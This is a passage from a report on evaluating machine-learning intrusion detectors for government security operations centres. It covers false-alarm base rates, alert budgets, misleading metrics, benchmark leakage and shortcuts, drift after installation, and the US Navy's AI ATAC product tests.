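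Other detectors make very few decisions. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) evaluates detectors for industrial plants. Such a detector may make one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. It would raise about three false alerts a day at the same 0.1% false positive rate that produced 10,000 in the worked example.

Suppose the SOC in the worked example opens one case per machine instead of one per flow, and the network has 10,000 machines, four of which an intruder controls. If the 10,000 false alerts fall on machines at random, they affect about 6,300 machines, and precision drops to 0.06%. If they all come from 200 unusual machines, such as backup servers, the SOC has 204 cases and precision is 2%. At ten minutes a case, that is 34 hours of work, compared with 1,680 hours for one case per flow. Grouping by machine therefore saves much more time when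 false alerts come from a few machines than when they are spread across the network.

Counting whole incidents instead of individual flows mainly changes recall. If all 100 malicious flows belong to one intrusion, a single alert on any of them may be enough to start an investigation. If its misses were independent, a detector that caught only 5% of malicious flows would still have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of raising at least one alert, so the agency could set a very strict threshold and remove most false alerts. But the flows of one intrusion resemble each other, so a detector that misses one will probably miss many. Larroche notes that catching half the malicious logins at Los Alamos does not mean missing half of all intrusions. However, every labelled login there belongs to the same staged intrusion, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate what share of intrusions a detector would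 catch.

Grouping merges true alerts as well as false ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115.6 million network alerts that the SOC of a US supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022 (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*). One intruder took over a database server and used it to attack outside machines, setting off 1,069 alerts of one type that an analyst would call a single incident. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the period, four of which could not be found from the network alerts.

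In the same study, only 0.01% of the alerts related to a successful attack. At least 27% concerned failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that SOC staff attribute most of their false alarms to benign triggers. Precision at this SOC is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, or above 27% if failed attempts count too. An agency might reasonably want to know about failed attempts, but it should not disconnect a machine because of one.

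Choosing carefully what a detector judges can bring false alarms down to a workable number. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) started with 784 million logins between machines inside Dropbox over 15 months. It removed approved automatic logins and those that gave nobody meaningful access, such as print jobs, which left 3.5 million. It then examined paths of several logins instead of single ones, looking for paths on which somebody switches to new credentials and reaches a machine they previously couldn't access. It detected 309 of 327 attacks, nearly all simulated, with fewer than nine false alarms a day.

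Nine false alarms a day is about one for every 860 logins left after filtering, or one for every 190,000 of the original logins. Because of the filtering, Hopper cannot catch an intruder who moves only through the excluded connections.

### When two detectors must agree

Another remedy is to raise an alert only if two detectors both flag the flow. Suppose both have the error rates of the worked example and their errors are independent. The pair would then raise alerts for 98 of the 100 attacks and for one in a million harmless flows, which gives ten false alerts a day. Precision would rise from 1% to 91%.

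That calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two detectors' errors are independent. If they aren't, the result depends on how often the second detector flags the harmless flows that the first has already flagged, not on its overall false positive rate. If it flags 20% of those flows, 2,000 false alerts remain and precision is under 5%. For half the alerts to be true, the second detector has to clear 99% of those flows.

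Two detectors are likely to share some errors. Two anomaly detectors trained on the same weeks would both flag Scarfone and Mell's monthly maintenance job, and two classifiers trained on the same dataset share its gaps and wrong labels. A language model that sorts alerts may also repeat a detector's mistakes, because it works on flows that already look like attacks. A detector that uses different evidence, such as the processes running on the machine, is more likely to make different mistakes. Requiring two detectors to agree also lowers recall when the detectors are weaker. If each catches 70% of attacks and their misses are independent, both catch only 49%.

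Software that treats related signals as separate evidence can raise many false alerts, as Canale (2026) showed in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Canale simulated a company network with 200 people, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. The software kept a risk score R for each person or machine, and each new signal of weight w changed R to 1 − (1 − R) × (1 − w), which is the right formula for independent signals. It found 62% of the attacks and raised 290 false alerts a day. When Canale gave less weight to rules that fire often, false alerts fell to 30 a day and the software still found 62% of the attacks.

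### Why accuracy and the ROC curve look so good

The detector in the worked example is 99.9% accurate, which is less than the 99.999% of a program that never raises an alert.

Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, found the same effect in tests. One of their datasets had 20,000 harmless flows and 36 from an infiltration attack. Nearly every classifier they tried was at least 99.82% accurate, yet several did not find a single attack. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four outcomes, true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

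MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector scores 1, and the classifiers that found nothing scored 0. The best classifier on this attack found all 36 malicious flows and scored 0.986. Its accuracy was 99.995%, less than 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the classifiers that found nothing.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can identify a useless classifier, but a high MCC in testing does not hold on a network where attacks are rarer. The best classifier's results imply one false positive among 20,000 harmless flows. At that rate, the network with 10 million flows a day would produce 500 false alerts daily, precision would be 17% and MCC would fall to about 0.41. The rate itself is also unreliable because it is based on a single false positive.

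The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has a different weakness. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. In the worked example, only false positive rates below about 1 in 100,000 are tolerable, so about 99.999% of the range that the AUC averages over is unusable for a SOC.

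At Los Alamos, Larroche measured an AUC of 98.4% for the best of three published detectors. This means that, on average, the detector ranked 1.6% of harmless logins, or nearly six million, as more suspicious than a malicious one. Its average precision, the mean of the precision over all levels of recall, was 0.09%.

The table compares the performance of the worked example's detector on a balanced test set and on the working network. Its recall and false positive rate are the same in both. The AUC is calculated by drawing straight lines on the ROC plot from (0,0) to the point for the detector's one known threshold, and from there to (1,1).

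| Measure | 10,000 attacks, 10,000 harmless flows | 100 attacks, 9,999,900 harmless flows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| MCC | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Accuracy and AUC barely change as attacks become rarer, so they can look good even when most alerts are false. Precision, F1 and MCC show the problem, but only if the test data has a realistic share of attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives the same warning about precision and recall, and advises researchers to calculate the AUC only up to a workable false positive rate.

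Erbacher found that some papers use "false alarm rate" to mean the false positive rate, while others use it to mean the share of alerts that are false. In the worked example, the false positive rate is 0.1% and the share of alerts that are false is 99%.

### Recall within an alert budget

A more useful measure is recall within an alert budget, where the budget B is the number of false alerts the SOC can handle in a day. It is the share of attacks found by going down the alerts from the highest score to the lowest until the false ones exceed B a day. With B = 10, the network in the worked example needs a false positive rate of one in a million. Recall at that rate can't be inferred from a recall of 99% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

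Canale used this measure with a budget of ten, and it changed the ranking of the methods completely:

| Method | Recall at its usual threshold | False alerts a day | Recall within 10 false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Models of normal behaviour | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Combined signals from linked people and machines | 71% | 19 | 71% |

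Signatures have the highest recall in the table but are useless within the budget. The figures come from a simulation with ideal logs, so they are better evidence that the measure is useful than that any of the methods works.

Unlike precision, F1 or MCC, recall within a budget of false alerts does not improve just because a test contains too many attacks. Canale's simulation had about 35 attacks a day for 200 people, which is far too many to be realistic, but only false alerts count toward the budget. The amount of harmless traffic does have to be realistic. When Canale multiplied people and traffic by ten, recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32% for one of the combined methods, because each attack had to outrank ten times as many harmless events.

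Some researchers limit the total number of alerts instead. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) uses Recall@K, the share of all true alerts that appear among the K highest-ranked. This reflects an analyst's workload more closely, since true alerts take time too, but a single attack that sets off 1,069 alerts can fill the whole list. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.92 for ranking alerts by risk on eight datasets, against 0.72 for ranking by severity. Ranking by risk is clearly better, but an AUC does not show how many attacks a SOC would find in the first ten alerts.

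The budget measure can also make a detector look better than it would in practice, because the researcher chooses the threshold knowing which events were attacks, while an agency has to set it in advance. When Canale fixed thresholds on three simulated networks and applied them to seven others, the best methods kept nearly all their recall but exceeded ten false alerts a day on two to four of the seven.

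## Why do benchmark scores not carry over to a working network?

Few agencies can measure a detector's recall within an alert budget on their own traffic before they buy it, so they depend on published tests. Most of these tests use a handful of public datasets and follow the same pattern. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) describes how researchers propose a model, train and test it on one of the datasets, and report precision and recall close to 1. In practice they download a table of labelled flows, shuffle the rows, train the model on 70% or 80% of them and test it on the rest, but the resulting scores do not hold on working networks.

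In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was so little used in operational intrusion detection when it did well elsewhere. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the difference between unusual and malicious activity, the shortage of reliably labelled data, and how much traffic varies from one network to the next. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still treats their paper as the standard statement of the problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* later listed ten pitfalls and found at least three of them in each of the 30 papers it checked from leading security conferences.

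### Staged traffic

Four datasets come up again and again:

| Dataset | Harmless traffic | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KDD'99 (1999) | Simulation of a US Air Force network | Scripted, in four broad types |
| NSL-KDD (2009) | KDD'99 without its duplicate records | The same as KDD'99 |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | Laboratory network with a commercial traffic generator | Nine types, from the same generator |
| CICIDS2017 (2017) | Software imitating 25 users over five days | Staged at set times, including floods, port scans and password guessing |

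CICIDS2017, a dataset of staged traffic, is probably the most used benchmark. The paper that introduced it had 1,600 citations in the third quarter of 2022 and 4,200 by the end of 2024, according to *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025). With staged traffic, researchers know when the attacks happened and put no citizen's data at risk, but the traffic is far more regular than that of a ministry with 10,000 staff. Catillo and colleagues cite work showing that a classifier with one rule on one feature does fairly well on many academic datasets. They also cite tests in which the denial-of-service attacks from CICIDS2017 barely affected a properly configured web server, so a detector can score close to 100% on attacks that would have done little harm.

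The attacks in benchmark datasets also poorly match those that governments face. Tory and Hasan (2025), in *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets*, compared datasets with the techniques used against each sector, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They weighted each technique by how often the groups that the catalogue links to a sector use it, then calculated how much of the total weight each dataset covers. For government and defence, CICIDS2017 covers 11%. The best dataset, a 2024 reworking of UNSW-NB15 called CIC-UNSW-NB15, covers 46%. The figures are rough because a language model matched attacks to techniques, and in a trial it found the exact technique for only 64% of attacks. Still, most of the techniques used against a government agency would be new to a detector trained on CICIDS2017.

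### Wrong labels and broken flows

Nobody can label millions of flows by hand, so dataset makers often mark all traffic between the attacker and the victim during an attack as malicious. Catillo and colleagues warn that this mislabels harmless background traffic. The CICIDS2017 dataset also contained faulty flow records because CICFlowMeter, the program that produced them from packets, had bugs. Researchers used these records for about five years before several groups reported the errors. The program's settings were also poorly documented, including the timeout after which it splits a long connection into separate flows.

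Engelen and colleagues traced errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset to how its makers generated traffic, carried out attacks and assigned labels. Lanvin and colleagues re-examined the dataset independently. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports that both teams found the defects change measured detection performance. Scores from the original and the corrected data are therefore not comparable.

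Correction did not put an end to near-perfect scores, though. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors on a corrected release: a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. Zaro set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows. All four then detected at least 99.9% of the test flows from attack types they had seen in training. Bad labels are therefore not enough to explain why detectors do so well on this dataset and so much worse elsewhere. (The 1% target is also generous. On the network with 10 million flows a day it would mean about 100,000 false alerts daily.)

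### Leakage

A test is informative only if the test data are new to the model. Splitting a dataset randomly into training and test data makes leakage likely, meaning that information about the test data gets into training.

The simplest case is an exact copy of a flow in both the training and test data, which lets the model classify the test copy correctly from memory. Even in the corrected release of CICIDS2017, Zaro had to delete 384,746 duplicate flows, 18% of the total.

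Near-duplicate flows also inflate test scores, and they are harder to remove than exact copies. A password-guessing attack makes thousands of attempts that produce almost identical flows, and shuffling puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on a dataset of internet-connected devices with 3.6 million flows and 126 attack recordings. They split the data once by individual flow and once by recording, which kept each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. Attack recall was up to 14% higher with the split by flow than with the split by recording, for the same type of model.

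This problem is extreme in industrial plants, where each sensor reading is nearly the same as the one before it. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, recommends splitting the data by time but notes that leakage can still occur. If each input covers the last minute of readings, for instance, an input just after the split contains readings from before it.

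Leakage can also happen while researchers prepare the data. If they fill in missing values with the median of the whole dataset before splitting it, the training data will contain information from the test data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls splitting too late the most common defect in the detection literature. *GreenNIDS* (Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula, 2026) is a recent example. Its medians come from a sample of the data drawn before the final split, which is itself random. Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula disclose this and say they have not measured its effect, which may well be small.

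### Shortcuts

Even when the training and test data are cleanly separated, a model can detect attacks for the wrong reason, such as having memorised the attackers' addresses. It will still score well on test data from the same laboratory.

The dataset that Roy and Minu examined makes it easy for a model to detect attacks from the source and time of a flow. Excluding one attack type that works by diverting other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single computer. The dataset's makers also recorded each type of attack in its own period, so the time of a flow was nearly enough to determine its label.

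They then trained the same models on different feature sets and tested them on unseen recordings. With 55 features that describe only a flow's behaviour, such as its duration and packet sizes, LightGBM (a tree-based method similar to XGBoost) reached a macro-F1 of 92.6%. Adding timestamps raised this to 99.3%. A decision tree can test whether a flow falls between two dates, which removes most harmless traffic, and then use behaviour to sort the rest. A linear model cannot isolate scattered periods like this, and its score stayed at 90.6%. On a working network, every new flow is dated later than all the training data, so the gain from timestamps would disappear.

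Deleting only the addresses, as many researchers do, was not enough to improve LightGBM's macro-F1, which went from 88.4% to 88.1%. It rose to 92.6% only when Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and application details such as the browser name. That gain is uncertain because the scores varied by six to eight points between the three random splits.

The features that allow shortcuts can also carry real information. With all the features, LightGBM detected 28% of the dataset's DNS beaconing, in which malware reports to its controller through name lookups. With behavioural features alone, it detected none. This traffic looks like any other lookup to a model that sees only sizes and timings. For an agency worried about patient, state-backed intruders, missing this attack entirely matters more than the improved average, and macro-F1 does not show this.

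### Splitting by time

A working detector is trained on past traffic and then classifies new traffic. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets breaks this order, since the model can learn from flows recorded after those in the test set.

Zaro measured how much performance drops when the data is split chronologically, with the earliest 70% of each attack family and of the harmless traffic used for training. The random forest still detected 99.5% of known attacks and XGBoost 99.8%, but the convolutional neural network fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. The false positive rate rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, because the threshold was set on earlier traffic. These losses are modest, but the recording covers only five days and every attack family appears in both the training and test data.

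A strict split by date is also a problem in CICIDS2017, because its attacks cluster on certain days and the date of the cut decides which attacks end up in the test. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, Youssef (2026) arranged the same 1.6 million records in two orders, one by date and one with the days interleaved, and each time kept the last 15% for testing. The two test sets shared only 32.5% of their records. Attacks made up 68% of the test data in date order and 25% in interleaved order, and the ranking of the two detectors reversed between the tests. On the shared records, the same detector did better under both orders, so Youssef attributes the reversal to the choice of test records and not to the order in which the detectors saw the data.

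Youssef also describes a 2026 study by Biswas of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CICIDS2017. Detection collapsed when the data was split strictly by date, but Biswas traced the collapse to attack families that were missing from the earlier data, not to gradual change in familiar ones. A poor result on a split by date may therefore mean only that the test data included kinds of attack that were absent from the training data.

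### Attacks absent from training

The ability to catch new attacks is the main selling point of learned detectors over signatures. To test it, researchers remove one family of attacks from the training data, retrain the model and count how many flows from that family it flags.

*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) reports a test of three published detectors for industrial plants on attacks left out of their training. The detectors largely failed to detect these attacks, and training on one attack seldom helped them detect another. In this respect they behaved much more like signature systems than like the anomaly detectors their designers had promised.

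Zaro ran the same test on office-type traffic with the four detectors that had found nearly every known attack. The table shows the share of flows detected when the family in each row was missing from training, again with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless flows. The last row also includes botnet traffic and attacks on web applications, which had too few flows to judge separately.

| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
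|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service from one source | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Denial of service from many sources | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Average of six families | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

All four models detected the flood from many sources, probably because it resembles the single-source flood that remained in the training data. Port scans and password guessing don't closely resemble any attack left in the training data, and three of the four models missed at least 90% of each.

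The averages also hide large differences between training runs. Zaro repeated each test five times with different random samples of the training data. The random forest detected more than 80% of port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The transformer detected 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. An agency that trained such a model only once would have no way of knowing whether it had a version that detected these attacks well.

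Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks, so Zaro trained two of them on harmless traffic only. They detected 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on average. Normal traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, and an attack must look stranger than nearly all of them to cross a threshold set at 1%. Both detectors still had an AUC of about 0.9, which again shows that a detector can have a high AUC and miss most attacks at a usable threshold.

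The tree-based models did better on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The random forest detected 83% of flows from missing families and XGBoost 71%, while the convolutional network detected 28.5%. Zaro also cites earlier work by Sarhan and colleagues, who found that detectors catch most unseen types of attack and fail mainly on those whose features differ markedly from the training examples. Researchers are still repeating this kind of test. Spanos and Kantzavelou did so in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), where they call the impression left by ordinary scores an "illusion of model efficacy".

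### A different network

All the tests so far use training and test data from the same laboratory. A harder test is to train a detector on one dataset and apply it to another.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, using UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a random forest was 95.1% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% accurate on TON_IoT. Its accuracy was 38% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and 40% when it was trained on TON_IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15.

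Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored well in one direction, with 78% accuracy on TON_IoT, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged practically every record, harmless ones included. They also imply that 78% of the test records were attacks, so a program that always raised an alert would have scored the same. The same calculation implies that the random forest flagged 38% of the attacks and about 62% of the harmless records, which is worse than guessing.

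The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The two datasets share only seven features, and Hossain and colleagues do not report how the models perform with those seven inside a single dataset, so part of the loss may come from the missing features rather than the change of network. Results below chance may also mean that the same number stood for different things in the two datasets, for example if each numbered the protocols differently.

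A milder comparison is to train each detector from scratch on each dataset. *Expectations Versus Reality* (Huynh, Hesford and colleagues, 2025) evaluated four published detectors on five datasets, after problems with code and data had complicated attempts to run others. No detector was best on all five datasets. One reached an F1 of 0.99 on a single dataset, while the most consistent averaged 0.81 across all five. An agency that chooses a detector because it scored best on one dataset may well choose the wrong one for its own network.

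Tory and Hasan tested two random forests on live traffic, one trained on NSL-KDD and the other on CIC-UNSW-NB15. Both used the same flow features and an alert threshold of 0.5. They ran six kinds of network scan in a test network, for 30 seconds each, with ordinary web, DNS and remote-login traffic before and after. The sensor recorded 232,905 flows.

| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
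| NSL-KDD | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Tory and Hasan prefer the second detector because it found every scan flow and has the higher F1. But it flagged 38% of the harmless flows. Its precision looks tolerable only because nearly half the test traffic was attack traffic. On the network with 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, it would raise 3.8 million false alerts a day, and its precision would be about 0.003%. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the test does not show how much recall would remain.

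The detector trained on the much older dataset raised no false alerts, so a SOC would probably prefer it, but its results are also open to doubt. It flagged between 8,330 and 8,335 flows in each of the six scans, which suggests that it reacted to one recurring kind of flow rather than to scanning in general. The background traffic was repetitive and lasted only a few minutes, so the absence of false alerts is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. Tory and Hasan also labelled the attacks by time window, a practice Catillo and colleagues warn about. The test covered only reconnaissance, so it doesn't show whether either detector can find a break-in, stolen credentials or data leaving the network. Exercises with human attackers come closer to testing this.

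### Drift after installation

A detector that passed every test above would still lose accuracy after installation, because networks change. A new backup product creates large transfers that were not in the training data. When a service moves to encrypted connections, sensors can no longer read features from the content, and packet sizes change. After a reorganisation, hundreds of staff connect to servers they had never used. At a tax office, traffic multiplies before the filing deadline, and a model trained on traffic from June to September has no example of this. Changes like these mostly cause false alerts, while changes in attackers' tools usually cause missed attacks.

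Researchers need several years of labelled traffic to measure drift properly, and little exists. Tory and Hasan cite studies by Viegas and colleagues (2020) and dos Santos and colleagues (2022) as evidence that learned detectors become less effective over time. The 2022 study used four years of real network traffic. Zaro's false positive rates rose by about half even within the five days of CICIDS2017.

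The share of attacks changes too. Youssef examined three recordings from LITNET-2020, a dataset collected over about ten months, and found that attacks made up 0.2% of the test records in one and 15.8% in another. A detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 64% on the first and 99% on the second. A SOC that sees its precision fall should therefore check whether attacks have become rarer before it blames the model.

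Retraining helps a detector keep up with changes in the network, but it can also teach the detector to accept an intrusion. Suppose an intruder has copied files from a benefits server every night for three weeks. An anomaly detector retrained on the past month's traffic will come to treat the nightly transfer as routine. A detector retrained once a year will not, but it will keep flagging every system the agency has installed since the last retraining. No schedule avoids both problems, and an attacker who can guess the schedule may exploit it, which is a form of poisoning.

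Supervised detectors need new labels as well as new traffic. If the agency labels every flow harmless unless an analyst confirmed an attack, each missed intrusion goes into the training data as an example of harmless activity. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* suggests waiting until labels have settled, which gives investigators time to find what they missed. However, the model then always lags behind the network by the length of the wait.

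Youssef describes two systems from 2026, FIRCE and FADES, that retrain only when a statistical check on incoming traffic detects drift. This avoids unnecessary updates, but the check shows only that traffic has changed, so someone still has to find out whether the cause is a new backup product or an intruder. An agency can also limit the damage by running the old model beside the new one for a while and reviewing the flows that only the old one flags. If the nightly transfer from the benefits server is among them, an analyst can still notice it before the old model is retired.

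### What benchmarks are still good for

Verkerken and colleagues make a reasonable case for using public datasets. They accept that a detector must be shown to work on the network it will protect, but argue that a research paper can be valuable without aiming at deployment. Unlike private traffic from a ministry, a shared dataset lets anyone repeat an experiment and compare methods under equal conditions.

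*GreenNIDS* is a good example of the narrower use. Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula trained nine model configurations on twelve datasets, with two tasks per dataset, and recorded scores, training time, memory and estimated energy. Only a quarter of the 216 runs met all the study's limits. The results are useful to a team with a small computing budget, but Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula state that the study does not measure the burden of false alarms or performance on other networks.

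The reply is weaker for comparisons of detection itself. On known attacks, Zaro's four detectors all scored at least 99.9%, so the usual test could not rank them. In the test with missing families, the best scored 76% and the worst 23%. Youssef's reversed ranking is another reason for caution. A public dataset can expose a weak detector, since one that cannot find port scans in a tidy laboratory recording is unlikely to find them in a ministry, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a detector will work there.

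Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, propose systematically combining existing datasets, so that a detector can be trained or tested on attacks from several networks without anyone having to label new data. They tried this on six datasets and report both benefits and risks. One risk is that a model learns to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* advises against mixing data from incompatible sources for a similar reason.

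### What a sound evaluation includes

Much of the remedy costs little. Leaving out an attack family takes only a few extra training runs, as Zaro points out. For a test on public data, the work discussed here supports the following steps:

- Use a corrected dataset, remove duplicates, and drop addresses, timestamps and any other feature that gives away the laboratory's layout.
- Split the data by recording or by date before any other processing, and check which attacks end up on each side.
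- Set the threshold on separate validation data, never on the test data.
- Withhold whole attack families, and report each family and each repetition as well as the average.
- Report recall at a false positive rate that a SOC could afford, which for most networks is far below 1%.
- Include a simple model for comparison, and repeat the test on a second dataset.

None of this replaces a test on the agency's own network. Such a test is difficult because an agency has plenty of harmless traffic but few labelled attacks, and it cannot let researchers attack live servers. Verkerken and colleagues built ConCap to supply labelled attacks. It runs an attack between isolated containers (lightweight software environments that each act like a separate computer), records the traffic and labels it automatically. The labels are reliable because the containers carry no other traffic. The agency can then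 add this attack traffic to its own harmless traffic, including attacks on recently discovered flaws that no public dataset contains.

Combining two sources in this way could create a new shortcut if the generated attacks differ from the agency's traffic in some irrelevant respect. Verkerken and colleagues found negligible differences between ConCap's flows and those from a physical network. They also found that learned detectors treated ConCap's flows much like those from benchmark datasets and a real smart-home network. A government network is larger and busier than a smart home, so an agency should repeat that check, for example by running harmless activity through ConCap as well. If the detector flags that activity, it has learned to recognise ConCap.

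Such a test also has to run long enough to include the network's unusual periods, which for a tax office means at least one filing deadline. The testers should fix the threshold beforehand and count false alerts for each day, because a yearly average would hide the week in which the SOC could not keep up.

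## How well do detectors do in realistic tests and live use?

Few agencies can run a test like that themselves, but the US Navy paid for similar tests through prize challenges it held in 2019 and 2020, called Artificial Intelligence Applications to Autonomous Cybersecurity (AI ATAC). Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, tested the commercial products that vendors entered. These are still the most direct government tests of commercial machine-learning detectors, but they are about six years old, and vendors have since retrained or replaced their products.

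### AI ATAC 1: malicious files

The challenge the Navy launched in July 2019 concerned malware (malicious software) on individual computers. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports results for eight detectors without naming the vendors. Four were machine-learning endpoint products entered for the prize. The researchers added two signature-based endpoint products, a machine-learning detector that examines files as they cross the network, and a machine-learning file classifier that a technology company supplied as a software component.

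The test used 100,000 files, half of them malicious. About 1,000 of the malicious files were new programs that no vendor had seen. For each file, the researchers' software started a fresh virtual Windows computer with the detector installed, delivered the file, waited about 90 seconds, opened or ran the file, and waited again. This allowed a detector to react to either the file's content or its behaviour. The detectors had no internet access, which ruled out products that query their vendor's servers.

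The table shows each detector's recall.

| Detector | All malicious files | Known malicious programs | New malicious programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four learned endpoint products | 45–51% | 60–88% | 28–46% |
| Two signature endpoint products | 49% and 65% | 68% and 77% | 4% and 4% |
| Learned network detector | 79% | 91% | 59% |
| Learned file classifier | 60% | 94% | 60% |

The learned endpoint products found about ten times as much new malware as the signature products, which is good evidence for machine learning's main selling point. They still missed more than half of the new malware, and 23% of the new programs got past all eight detectors. On already public malware, the signature products did about as well as the learned endpoint products, and one signature product had the highest overall recall of the six endpoint products.

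Recall over all files is so low partly because many products concentrate on programs, while nearly half of the malicious files were of other types, such as PDFs, web pages and text. One machine-learning product detected 79% of malicious programs and 32% of malicious compressed files, but none of the malicious files of the other eight types. Some of the misses may also be due to flaws in the test, since Bridges and colleagues did not check the labels or make sure that each piece of malware ran as intended.

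Precision was high, between 98.9% and 99.98%, partly because half the files in the test were malicious. The precision and recall figures imply false positive rates between about 0.01% and 0.7%. To estimate costs, Bridges and colleagues assumed that a computer receives 50,000 files a year and that 1.16% of them, or 580, are malicious. One of the machine-learning products had a precision of 99.1% in the test and a false positive rate of 0.39%. At the assumed rates, it would find 260 malicious files a year and flag about 193 harmless ones, so its precision would be 57%. If malware were a tenth as common, precision would drop to about 12%.

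At 193 false alerts per computer a year, an agency with 10,000 computers would get about 5,300 a day. The real number should be lower, because one exception for a widely used file would stop alerts about it on every computer. But the harmless files came mostly from popular download sites, and vendors have probably seen many of them before, so a ministry's own software may well trigger more false alerts.

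The researchers ranked the endpoint products by simulated cost for one computer over a year. Checking an alert costs $35.05, mostly for half an hour of an analyst's time, and responding to a real infection costs another $140. The damage from a malicious file starts near zero, climbs fastest a minute after the file runs, and levels off at $1,000, so a missed file costs about 28 times as much as a false alert. Recall and speed therefore mostly determined the ranking. A signature product ranked first at $206,263, and the best machine-learning product cost $291,279.

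Those totals are implausibly high for a single computer. Bridges and colleagues call the model a worst case because it assumes that every computer meets malware that no other computer on the network has reported. The ranking also depends on how common and how damaging new malware is. If 1% of malicious files are new and each can do about $35,500 of damage instead of $1,000, the learned products start to beat both signature products. When a product flags a harmless file, the model includes only the cost of the analyst's time. It omits the cost of any interruption, such as when the product quarantines a file that a benefits office needs that morning.

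Oak Ridge had seen a similar pattern in the summer of 2019, in a four-week exercise for the Navy that used more than 4,000 files. Machine-learning tools did better on new malware and obscure file types, while signatures did well on familiar software. The group's leader, Justin Beaver, told the laboratory's news service that the two "complemented each other" and that operators still had to investigate what the tools flagged (ORNL, 2019).

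### AI ATAC 2: a whole network

The next challenge, in 2020, was much closer to how a government would use network intrusion detection. Nichols, Spakes and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning*. About a dozen vendors' tools, most of them hardware, monitored the same network at the same time. A device copied every packet to each tool, so all of them were tested on the same traffic. The tools received only this traffic, without log files or directory data.

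The background traffic was real and averaged 1.25 gigabits per second, enough to represent more than 1,000 users. In some tests the researchers quadrupled it to see whether the tools could keep up. Most of the tools had several weeks to learn what was normal. Penetration testers (people hired to break into systems) and automated attack software then ran multi-step campaigns, some noisy and some subtle, including attacks new to the tools.

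Much of the work went into removing the shortcuts that spoil public datasets. The attackers needed vulnerable machines, and a learned detector might have singled those machines out because they were new or unusually quiet. Nichols and colleagues therefore created about 400 machines that logged in and out, exchanged mail and visited websites, and gave them addresses scattered among those in the background traffic. The machines sent their measurements over a separate network to keep them out of the traffic that reached the tools under test.

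This design avoids most of the faults of laboratory benchmarks, but real background traffic may contain an intrusion that nobody knows about. A tool's alert about it would be counted as false unless someone investigates.

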